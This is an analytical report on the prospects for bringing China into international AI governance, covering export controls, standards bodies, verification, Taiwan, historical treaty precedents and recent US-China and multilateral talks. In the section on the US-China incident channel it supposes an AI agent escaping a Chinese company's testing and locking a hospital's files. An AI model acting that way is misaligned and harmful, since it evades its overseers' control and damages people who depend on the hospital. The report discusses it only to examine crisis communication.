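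Chinese officials have long accused Washington of "overstretching" national security, meaning that it labels ordinary commercial technology a threat to hold back a competitor. The United States argues that the same chips can train models for armies and for advertisers, and that a seller cannot control how they are used. Both claims can be true, and Amodei's September essay shows why Beijing finds them hard to separate. The essay asked for cooperation with China on pacing and for continued limits on chips, and the state-run *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that the question from Beijing's side is what cooperation on safety would consist of if China must also lose access to computing power.

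Export controls have not always kept rivals from agreeing on shared limits. Washington and Moscow signed arms-control treaties while the West kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union. But those treaties covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, and neither side expected the other to use the talks to keep it poor. China would see a shared limit on training compute differently, because it already has fewer of the best chips and the limit could make a temporary shortage permanent.

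Pax Silica may also force countries to choose between Washington and Beijing. American officials said at its launch in December 2025 that they did not mean to isolate any one country. But in August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. It warned that joining China's rival framework would probably mean exclusion from Washington's coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read (ChinaTechNews, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed forcing countries to take sides (Sajid, *China says nations free to choose AI models*, 2026).

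Ten Pax Silica countries signed a further declaration in mid-November, promising to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists them: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department announced the declaration one day before the new chip rule and four days before Trump was due to meet Xi. American officials hoped to agree at that meeting on ways to share tests of advanced systems. A country like Singapore, which sells to both powers, could be the natural host for shared rules, but the August draft, if Washington sent it in that form, would penalize such a country for taking that role.

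### The Entity List and standards committees

American export controls have already disrupted technical rulemaking once, by accident. Supplying American-controlled goods, software or technology to a foreign organisation on the Entity List requires a license. "Technology" includes know-how, so an engineer who explains a design at a committee meeting may be exporting it to everyone in the room.

The Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Huawei was a central member of the committees writing 5G standards. The department changed its rules for standards meetings repeatedly over the next five years.

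| Date | What the department did | Effect on committee work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Listed Huawei, then issued a temporary permit that covered 5G standards | American companies could stay for the time being |
| August 2019 | Dropped standards work from the permit | Many companies left projects that included Huawei |
| June 2020 | Allowed them to share low-level technology with Huawei in standards bodies | Other listed Chinese companies were still a risk |
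| September 2022 | Extended the exception to most listed organisations | It left out more than 400 listed under other provisions |
| July 2024 | Extended it to those as well | The limit on what kind of technology they could share stayed |

Some standards organisations also planned to leave the United States or restrict American participation, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei* (2020). The foundation behind RISC-V, an open chip design, moved to Switzerland. The gap lasted longer in AI than in telecoms because the Commerce Department had also listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, three of China's leading AI companies, in October 2019, and the 2020 exception covered only Huawei.

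The US Commerce Department came to regard its own rule on sharing technology with listed companies as a mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* concluded that the security threat from giving up American participation in standards work "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology with those companies. One company told the department that listed firms might keep security flaws to themselves if they were shut out and wrote their own standards. The worry that excluded firms would withhold information applies even more to AI incidents.

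The 2024 exception covers only technology under the lightest controls, plus some cryptography, and only for standards that the committee intends to publish. That is enough for most of SC 42's work. It would probably not cover Nvidia and Huawei engineers working together on a tamper-proof chip that reports how much training it has done, because the details of advanced chips fall under stricter controls. The technical work needed to make a treaty verifiable is therefore among the hardest for American and Chinese engineers to do together, unless the department writes another exception.

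### What would China let others see?

China's official statements strongly favour international rules. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world "urgently" needed consensus on governing AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Liao Fan, who heads the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the state-run *Guangming Daily* in September 2026 that the UN should be at the centre of regulation, with shared security protocols and help for poorer countries. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) presents this as a demand from Beijing. That overstates the standing of one scholar's article, though a state newspaper would be unlikely to publish a view that officials disliked.

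Supporting AI rules in general commits a country to little. Before the General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States backed the call (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The agreement that founded China's own organisation contains no right of inspection.

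Beijing is likely to resist inspectors. Chinese arms-control scholars, including Li Bin of Tsinghua University, have long argued that openness hurts the weaker side more, because a small nuclear force survives partly by being hard to find. In AI, an accurate count of China's chips would show Washington how well its export limits were working and where to tighten them, and might also expose smugglers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. At 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling, that would be about a million chips. A Chinese company that declared such chips to an international register would give evidence to American prosecutors.

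The export limits and the inspections interfere with each other. Negotiators could avoid this conflict with a register that records the number and location of chips but not their suppliers, or with an amnesty for chips already installed. Either would anger members of the US Congress who want the smuggling punished. China does accept some intrusive checks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit its chemical plants, but they do not report to a country that is trying to limit China's chemical industry.

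Chinese officials have offered principles for military AI that a government can endorse without letting anyone inspect its weapons. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for guardrails in May 2026, according to Segye Ilbo's *中 외교수장, 유엔서 AI 군사분야 응용 규범 마련 강조*. In September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to avoid an arms race and to leave the final decision to humans (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026)). The United States is no more willing to open its military laboratories. Almost every proposal for an AI body leaves out military systems, which at least keeps this dispute out of the negotiations.

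China's most distinctive objection is to foreigners judging what its chatbots may say. In his 2023 initiative, Xi opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and called on suppliers to obey local law. No drafting could resolve the conflict that would arise if an international test of factual accuracy included a question about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A model would break Chinese rules by answering correctly and fail the test by refusing.

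Negotiators can leave such questions out, and most people who worry about catastrophic risks would be glad to. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Human-rights groups would then object that an international body was certifying a Chinese model as safe while the model censored its users. Stating on the certificate exactly which dangers the testers had examined would weaken that objection but not remove it.

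### Would China keep its promises?

Western governments suspect that China's experts on technical committees follow state orders. They also suspect that its government would sign an agreement and then break it.

An episode at Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, supports the suspicion about committees. In 2016 the companies writing the 5G standards chose between competing methods of correcting transmission errors, and in one of the votes Lenovo backed a method that Huawei's rivals favoured. When this became widely known in China in 2018, Lenovo faced a public outcry accusing it of being unpatriotic, and its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a letter saying that Chinese companies should stand together. But this pressure came two years after the vote, which suggests that Lenovo had been free to vote for its own interests at the time.

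Other governments also steer their companies. The 2023 US standards strategy aimed to strengthen American leadership in critical technologies, although it left the committee work to private companies. China also has only one vote in ISO and IEC, no matter how many experts it sends, and open discussion of a draft exposes a bad proposal regardless of who pays its author.

China's record of keeping international commitments is mixed. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer such attacks from China around that time, but in late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China had broken the deal. China also rejected the 2016 ruling against it by a tribunal under the law-of-the-sea convention, which China had ratified.

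The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is a more encouraging case. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were rising. A study the next year used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. The authorities there raided factories, and emissions fell quickly. Outsiders had detected violations by Chinese companies without entering the country. Air measurements taken abroad can't detect an AI training run, so an AI agreement would need other means of detection to produce the same result.

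Newer accusations against Chinese companies are weak evidence that Beijing would break a rule it had helped to write. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. Distillation and chip smuggling show that Chinese companies want what the United States withholds, and may break American law or a company's terms of use, but Beijing never promised to prevent either.

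Chinese negotiators, in turn, would reasonably want to know whether an AI agreement would survive the next American election. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and it has twice left the Paris climate agreement.

### Taiwan

Beijing has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971, and Taiwan's government has had no seat there or in the UN's agencies. Beijing treats Taiwan as part of China and opposes any step that implies otherwise. ICAO let Taiwanese officials attend its assembly as guests in 2013 but did not invite them in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

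For most AI rules, excluding Taiwan would be unjust but not much of a practical problem. It would be a practical problem for a system of checks based on chips, because factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Any register that began with the manufacturer would begin there. A UN body could not easily seat Taiwan, and a group that did seat it as a state would lose China's participation. Even the ten countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration in November did not include Taiwan.

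Diplomats have found ways to include Taiwan without settling its status. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to APEC as Chinese Taipei. It also belongs, alongside China, to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, which applies the Financial Action Task Force's rules in the region. The closest precedent is the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member. An AI agency could similarly examine TSMC's shipping records without any decision on Taiwan's status. Private standards bodies avoid the question by admitting companies, so Huawei and Taiwan's MediaTek can work on the same mobile standards.

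Disputes over Taiwan can also halt talks on unrelated subjects. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control consultations with the United States in protest at American arms sales to the island. AI negotiations would face the same risk throughout, and a permanent organisation with its own staff and calendar would withstand it better than occasional meetings between senior officials.

### If only Washington had to be persuaded

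The table shows the obstacles that would remain even if Beijing agreed to join a shared system of AI rules on whatever terms the others proposed.

| Obstacle | Particular to China? | After a Chinese yes |
|---|---|---|
| American refusal of any global authority | No | Unchanged |
| Fear of losing the AI race | Yes, as China is the only close rival | Much weaker, if each side can check the other |
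| Membership by shared values | Partly; it would shut out other autocracies too | Still there until members change their practice |
| Limits on chips and know-how | Mostly | Still there, as American policy |
| Secrecy about laboratories and weapons | No | The American half remains |
| Political content rules | Largely | Gone, though negotiators could avoid them anyway |
| Doubts about compliance | No; each side has them about the other | Smaller once inspections have a record |
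| Taiwan | Yes | Gone, if the terms included a place for Taiwan |

American refusal is the hardest obstacle to get around, since it does not depend on China's behaviour. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, turned down a global framework at a meeting of Pax Silica partners in June 2026. He urged free-market countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the freedom to build and invest. China was not part of that group, yet Washington still opposed common regulation.

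The obstacles also vary with the rule. A cap on training compute faces nearly all of them, because it needs inspectors, chip records and a judgement about who is ahead. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council in September for something much smaller, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Countries could agree on that without revealing chip designs, ruling on a chatbot's politics or settling Taiwan's status. The United States would still have to accept that an American company's report might go to an office Americans did not run.

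## What brought China into earlier international bodies?

China has joined several international systems it once denounced or ignored, usually when joining brought it money, technology or export markets. Its early objections resemble the ones it raises about AI, particularly that richer countries wrote the rules to suit themselves. It has resisted agreements that would have limited its nuclear arsenal or territorial claims.

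### Taking over the seat at ICAO

Beijing replaced Taiwan's government at the United Nations in October 1971, and ICAO's Council recognised it on 19 November, but Beijing waited more than two years to take up its place. On 15 February 1974, its foreign minister told ICAO in a note that China would recognise the Chicago Convention, which the previous government had signed in 1944, and take part in ICAO's work from that day. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces the note in its treaty database.

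China wanted recognition, and it needed air links because it was opening up to the West. It conceded little. The minister required foreign aircraft on non-scheduled flights to get advance approval and follow an assigned route. He also insisted that ICAO's procedure for settling disputes not infringe on China's sovereignty.

China has sat on ICAO's Council ever since, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and its aviation regulator quickly grounded the 737 MAX in 2019. Its record on sharing bad news is weaker. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. ICAO's rules call for a public final report within a year if possible, but China had not published one three years later. An international rule on AI incidents would depend on the same kind of openness.

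### From "watchdog" to member at the IAEA

Chinese officials at first saw the IAEA as a "watchdog" for the developed countries' interests, as Sha Zukang, China's chief nuclear negotiator in the 1990s, recalls in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). In the 1970s China called the Non-Proliferation Treaty a conspiracy by the two superpowers to keep other countries from getting the bomb, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*. Sha says China also stayed out because other countries had concluded these agreements before Beijing entered the UN, so it felt no responsibility for them.

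China changed its mind about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when it wanted nuclear power stations. It joined on 1 January 1984, according to the IAEA, and Sha credits the agency with bringing China's nuclear industry up to international technical standards. China accepted inspections later and on its own terms. The Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* that China's delegate surprised the agency's 1985 annual conference by offering to open some civilian plants, without naming them. The safeguards agreement took effect on 18 September 1989.

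China signed an Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998 and became the first nuclear-weapon state to have one in force on 28 March 2002. The concession was limited, because the five recognised nuclear powers each negotiate their own version, and China's mainly covers its nuclear trade with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992, almost 24 years after it opened for signature. The date comes from a British minister's answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear power only if it tested a bomb before 1967. China had tested one in 1964, so it joined with the same status as the United States and did not have to give up any weapons. But it had to promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons,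 and to require safeguards on its nuclear exports.

China agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after its diplomatic situation changed, although the treaty's terms had not. It announced the decision in August 1991 during a visit by Toshiki Kaifu, Japan's prime minister. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, he was the first head of government from a major industrialised democracy to visit since the army's crackdown on protesters in June 1989. Washington had also been pressing China to sign, and joining was a way to repair relations without giving up much.

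China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it fully complied with it. During the 1980s it sold nuclear materials to South Africa, India, Pakistan and Argentina without requiring safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Changing Nuclear Posture*. In its *National Report of the People's Republic of China* (1995), the Chinese government told the treaty's members that it had strictly kept its obligations since joining. Around the same time, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan some 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges, for use at a laboratory outside safeguards. China's membership gave the United States a rule to cite, and the United States also threatened sanctions. Under that pressure, China promised in May 1996 to stop helping unsafeguarded facilities.

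In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Sha says that just before the conference Beijing decided on a 25-year limit, and that he talked his superiors out of it. More than 90 of the 178 members already sponsored an indefinite extension, many of them poor countries friendly to China, and he argued that opposing them would be politically wrong. Sha's account flatters him, and he misdates China's accession to both the IAEA and the treaty. But if that argument did persuade Beijing, an AI incident rule backed by most African and Asian governments would be hard for it to refuse.

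### The ozone fund

China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. The treaty limited the chemicals that refrigerators ran on, hundreds of millions of Chinese people did not yet own a refrigerator, and Western companies owned the substitutes. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told the members in London in June 1990 that two of the countries still outside held over a third of humanity and needed incentives to join. He plainly meant China and India.

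The London meeting agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, with up to $240 million for the first three years (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, 1990). China's delegate told the meeting that he would recommend ratification (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). China acceded on 14 June 1991 (United Nations, *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*). India, which received the same offer, followed a year later.

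By May 1997 China had received almost $150 million from the Multilateral Fund, 26% of everything it had allocated, according to *International Environment*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In 2011 the fund agreed to pay another $265 million for the next group of chemicals (IISD 2011). Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that the money was a major reason China ratified the protocol, and that China met its early targets for freezing production. Paying to convert a whole industry worked much better than paying factory by factory, because it closed loopholes.

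Besides the fund, the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out put pressure on China to join, because they threatened its future refrigerator exports. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* names two more motives, China's wish to look responsible and its environment agency's wish for more authority.

China's compliance has been good where outsiders could measure it. After illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China came to light, emissions there returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019, according to NOAA (2021), the American atmospheric agency. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, estimate that the episode left up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas in the region that have yet to leak out. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, conclude from air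 measurements that the phase-out of CFC-12, another banned gas, succeeded.

HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories in China, India and Russia release as a by-product, is a worse case. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that emissions are far higher than countries admit, but that officials take reports of the gas's destruction at face value. China tightened its rules in March 2026, including those on by-products (IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* (2026)).

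### Fifteen years to join the WTO

China asked on 10 July 1986 to resume its place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, according to the WTO's working-party report on the application. The talks stopped for six months after the crackdown of June 1989, and China missed its target of becoming a founding member of the WTO in January 1995, according to a timeline published by IATP, an American policy institute. It applied again in December 1995 and joined on 11 December 2001, 15 years and five months after its first request. The Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that the conference that approved China's membership also approved Taiwan's, so Beijing was willing to accept Taiwan's membership when the benefits of joining were large enough.

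China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) to secure access to foreign markets. Until then, the United States had decided each year whether to keep charging China its normal tariff rates. In return, China cut tariffs, opened industries to foreign companies and rewrote many laws. It also accepted terms that other members did not face, set out in the WTO's *Protocol on the Accession of the People's Republic of China*. For 15 years, other countries could ignore Chinese prices when deciding whether Chinese goods were being dumped, or sold unfairly cheaply abroad. If a Chinese bicycle sold for $80 both at home and abroad, an investigator comparing those prices would find no dumping. But an investigator who replaced the Chinese home price with a Mexican price of $120 could find a margin of $40 on the $80 export price and impose a 50% duty.

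The main clause behind this expired on 11 December 2016. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Accession Protocol* argues that members then had to apply the ordinary rules to Chinese goods. The EU and the United States disagreed, and China brought a case against the EU but let it lapse in 2020. Chinese officials could fairly conclude that a temporary disadvantage may continue past its end date, which matters for any AI agreement that starts by locking in the American lead.

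China's compliance with WTO rules has been mixed. It lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, and lifted its quotas in 2015. But it has been slow to disclose subsidies, and it still hasn't joined the agreement on government purchasing that it promised in 2001 to work towards. The US Trade Representative told Congress in January 2018 that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on the agreed terms. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019, so a member that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

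### Where China refused, and where it had no choice

American officials have repeatedly asked China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia. In 2020, Fu Cong of the foreign ministry said China would happily take part if the United States came down to its level. At the time, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s and the United States had about 3,750 warheads, so it would have had to scrap more than nine-tenths of them. The Pentagon estimates that China has since passed 600. Fu is now an ambassador and speaks for China on AI at the UN. Sha gave a similar answer to the president of the 1995 conference, who wanted China to set an example, saying that the superpowers should disarm first.

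China's objection would also apply to a cap on training compute. China was more flexible about nuclear testing, where a ban applied equally to all countries. It signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996, although neither it nor the United States has ratified it. During the talks, the United States wanted on-site inspections to require a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member council, and China wanted two-thirds. They settled on 30 votes.

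China helped negotiate the UN law-of-the-sea convention and ratified it in 1996. When the Philippines brought a case under the convention over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to appear. A tribunal ruled on 12 July 2016 that China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea had no legal basis, and Beijing called the ruling void. It argued that in 2006 it had used an option in the convention to exclude such disputes, but the tribunal held that the Philippine claims fell outside the exclusion. In 1974, China had raised the same objection with ICAO, opposing foreign judges in matters of territory.

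Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. The ban did not stop China from completing its own space station in 2022 or bringing back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. It did not cause the station programme either, since China had planned a station since 1992. The ban covers only bilateral work, which suggests that even a hostile Congress may leave room for multilateral meetings.

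### Four conditions, seven cases

China is often said to join international bodies when they offer equal status and a material benefit, their rules are still open to change, and their intrusion is limited. The table leaves out NASA because China had no decision to make.

| Case | Equal status | Material benefit | Rules open to change | Limited intrusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Yes | Air links | Partly | Yes | Joined 1974 |
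| IAEA | Yes | Help with nuclear power | Little | Yes | Joined 1984 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, as a nuclear power | Mostly diplomatic | No | Yes | Joined 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol | Better than equal | The fund | Yes | Yes | Joined 1991 |
| WTO | No | Export markets | Little | No | Joined 2001 |
| Nuclear arms talks | In form only | None obvious | Yes | No | Refused |
| South China Sea ruling | Yes | None | China helped write them | No | Rejected |

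Material benefit is the only condition that separates China's five accessions from its two refusals. It is also the easiest to find in hindsight, because one can name an advantage in almost any treaty. Each of the other conditions fails in at least one case. China accepted unequal terms at the WTO and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without changing its text. It also rejected the 2016 South China Sea ruling, although it had helped write the rules.

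Intrusive inspections matter to China mostly when they touch weapons or territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors China already admits, binds every member equally and restricts chemical trade with non-members. It may be the best precedent for inspecting AI data centres, but a data centre that serves both companies and the army would be more sensitive than a chemical plant and less sensitive than a missile base.

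Seven cases are not enough to estimate the odds that China would join an AI body. The five accessions all date from 1974 to 2001, and a single cause, the decision to open the economy, could explain most of them. China produced about 4% of the world's output in 2001 and now produces roughly a sixth, so it needs foreign markets and approval less. It can also found its own organisation, as it has done with WAICO. But one exception is enough to disprove a sweeping claim, and the cases show that China has sometimes accepted rules others wrote and admitted inspectors.

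The ozone case comes closest to an experiment, because China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the terms changed, and it joined within a year. But Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, warns against copying the protocol, and AI adds another difficulty. Rich countries lost nothing when China built refrigerators without CFCs, and everyone benefited from protecting the ozone layer. In AI, China most wants access to advanced chips, which would strengthen it as the country Washington regards as its main rival.

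## Which routes to including China are being tried or proposed?

Governments and scientists are trying several ways to bring China into shared AI rules. Washington and Beijing talk directly, a group of mostly middle-sized powers writes texts that China could sign later, and Britain wants to use the G20, where China is already a member. Scientists from China and the West also meet without waiting for their governments. China's leaders have offered the most in the direct talks, but by early December 2026 no route had produced a rule that anyone checks for compliance.

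### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American limits on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Observers did not think the talks had touched on who decides to fire nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

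The clearest result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments said so in their summaries. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The promise was easy to make, since no government wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and it is nearly impossible to verify, because an outsider cannot see how far a general relies on attack-warning software. Little further cooperation followed for 18 months, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

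In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The trade board the two leaders set up at the summit also seems to leave chips and AI "outside the room", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Keeping chips out of the AI talks makes them easier to hold, but negotiators could not agree on a limit on training without discussing how much computing power each side has.

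According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries in Shanghai in July. The timing weakens this explanation, since Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before the signing.

American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The two governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due by November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China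 AI hotline*). It is unclear whether that round took place.

The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and, as InfoCom pointed out, did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped and started locking the files of a hospital in Ohio, American officials would see an attack coming from Chinese servers. In a call within the hour, Chinese officials could explain that the company had lost control of the agent and how to stop it. But they would also be admitting that a Chinese company had done the damage, and without an agreed definition of an incident, an official would probably wait for permission to call. The Americans might also fail to get through. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese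 balloon.

Trump set limits on the dialogue as soon as he agreed to it, telling reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent sounded more willing in November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to the work of a standards body than anything else the two governments have discussed.

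### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the outcome differently. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's line does not mention weapons, and it describes Xi's proposal, which the two men may not have agreed to.

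Bessent's account is also ambiguous. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. A rule on all military decisions would require a sailor to approve the shot, while a rule on only major actions might let the computer fire without approval. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

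The Chinese wording is vaguer than Bessent's but covers more. Unlike his, it would apply to a civilian laboratory whose models are building their own successors, which is what most advocates of a standards body worry about.

The strongest objection to the bilateral route is that its results last only as long as both presidents find them useful. The talks have no treaty or permanent staff, and other countries where an escaped agent might do damage have no say in them. The talks' advantage is that the two governments have legal power over nearly every frontier developer.

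### The September call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Press reports often said that 22 countries had signed, but the Finnish announcement, *Tekoälyn nopea kehitys vaatii kansainvälistä yhteistyötä* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

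The leaders want independent evaluators to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

Parts of the appeal should suit Beijing, since it works through the UN, asks for scientific capacity in every region, and doesn't mention democracy or shared values. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he hoped the appeal would gather momentum and that guardrails were in the interest of both China and the United States. According to the Greek site Enikos, he personally preferred a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.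 Kenya signed both the appeal and the WAICO agreement, so governments do not have to choose between them.

The main problem is that the most capable developers are based in countries that did not sign. Apart from the EU's members, which can enforce the AI Act, the signatories are mostly asking other governments to act.

### The Paris call

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris call for AI safety and security, dated 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories:

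- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil-society groups and research institutes: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

Of the six governments, only France had not signed the September appeal. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part in the meeting, as did Bessent, but their governments are not listed as signatories. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's statement, mentions no Chinese participant.

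The companies promise to disclose the known risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common evaluation framework based on the work of the network of AI safety institutes. The governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays when an AI system causes large-scale cross-border harm.

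The main check is that testers are to publish their non-sensitive results in standard formats in a single public repository, so customers and journalists could see if a developer released a model that had done badly in a test. But the French statement contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed it.

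No Chinese company has signed either, but the call is still open to new signatories, and a company could probably join before its government did. Zhipu AI set a precedent with its commitments in Seoul.

### Would Beijing see terms set by others?

China would probably object if the coalition only offered it a finished text to sign. On 16 November Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" on AI. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that she was answering a question about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, so her remark does not show what Beijing thinks of an open call like the one in Paris.

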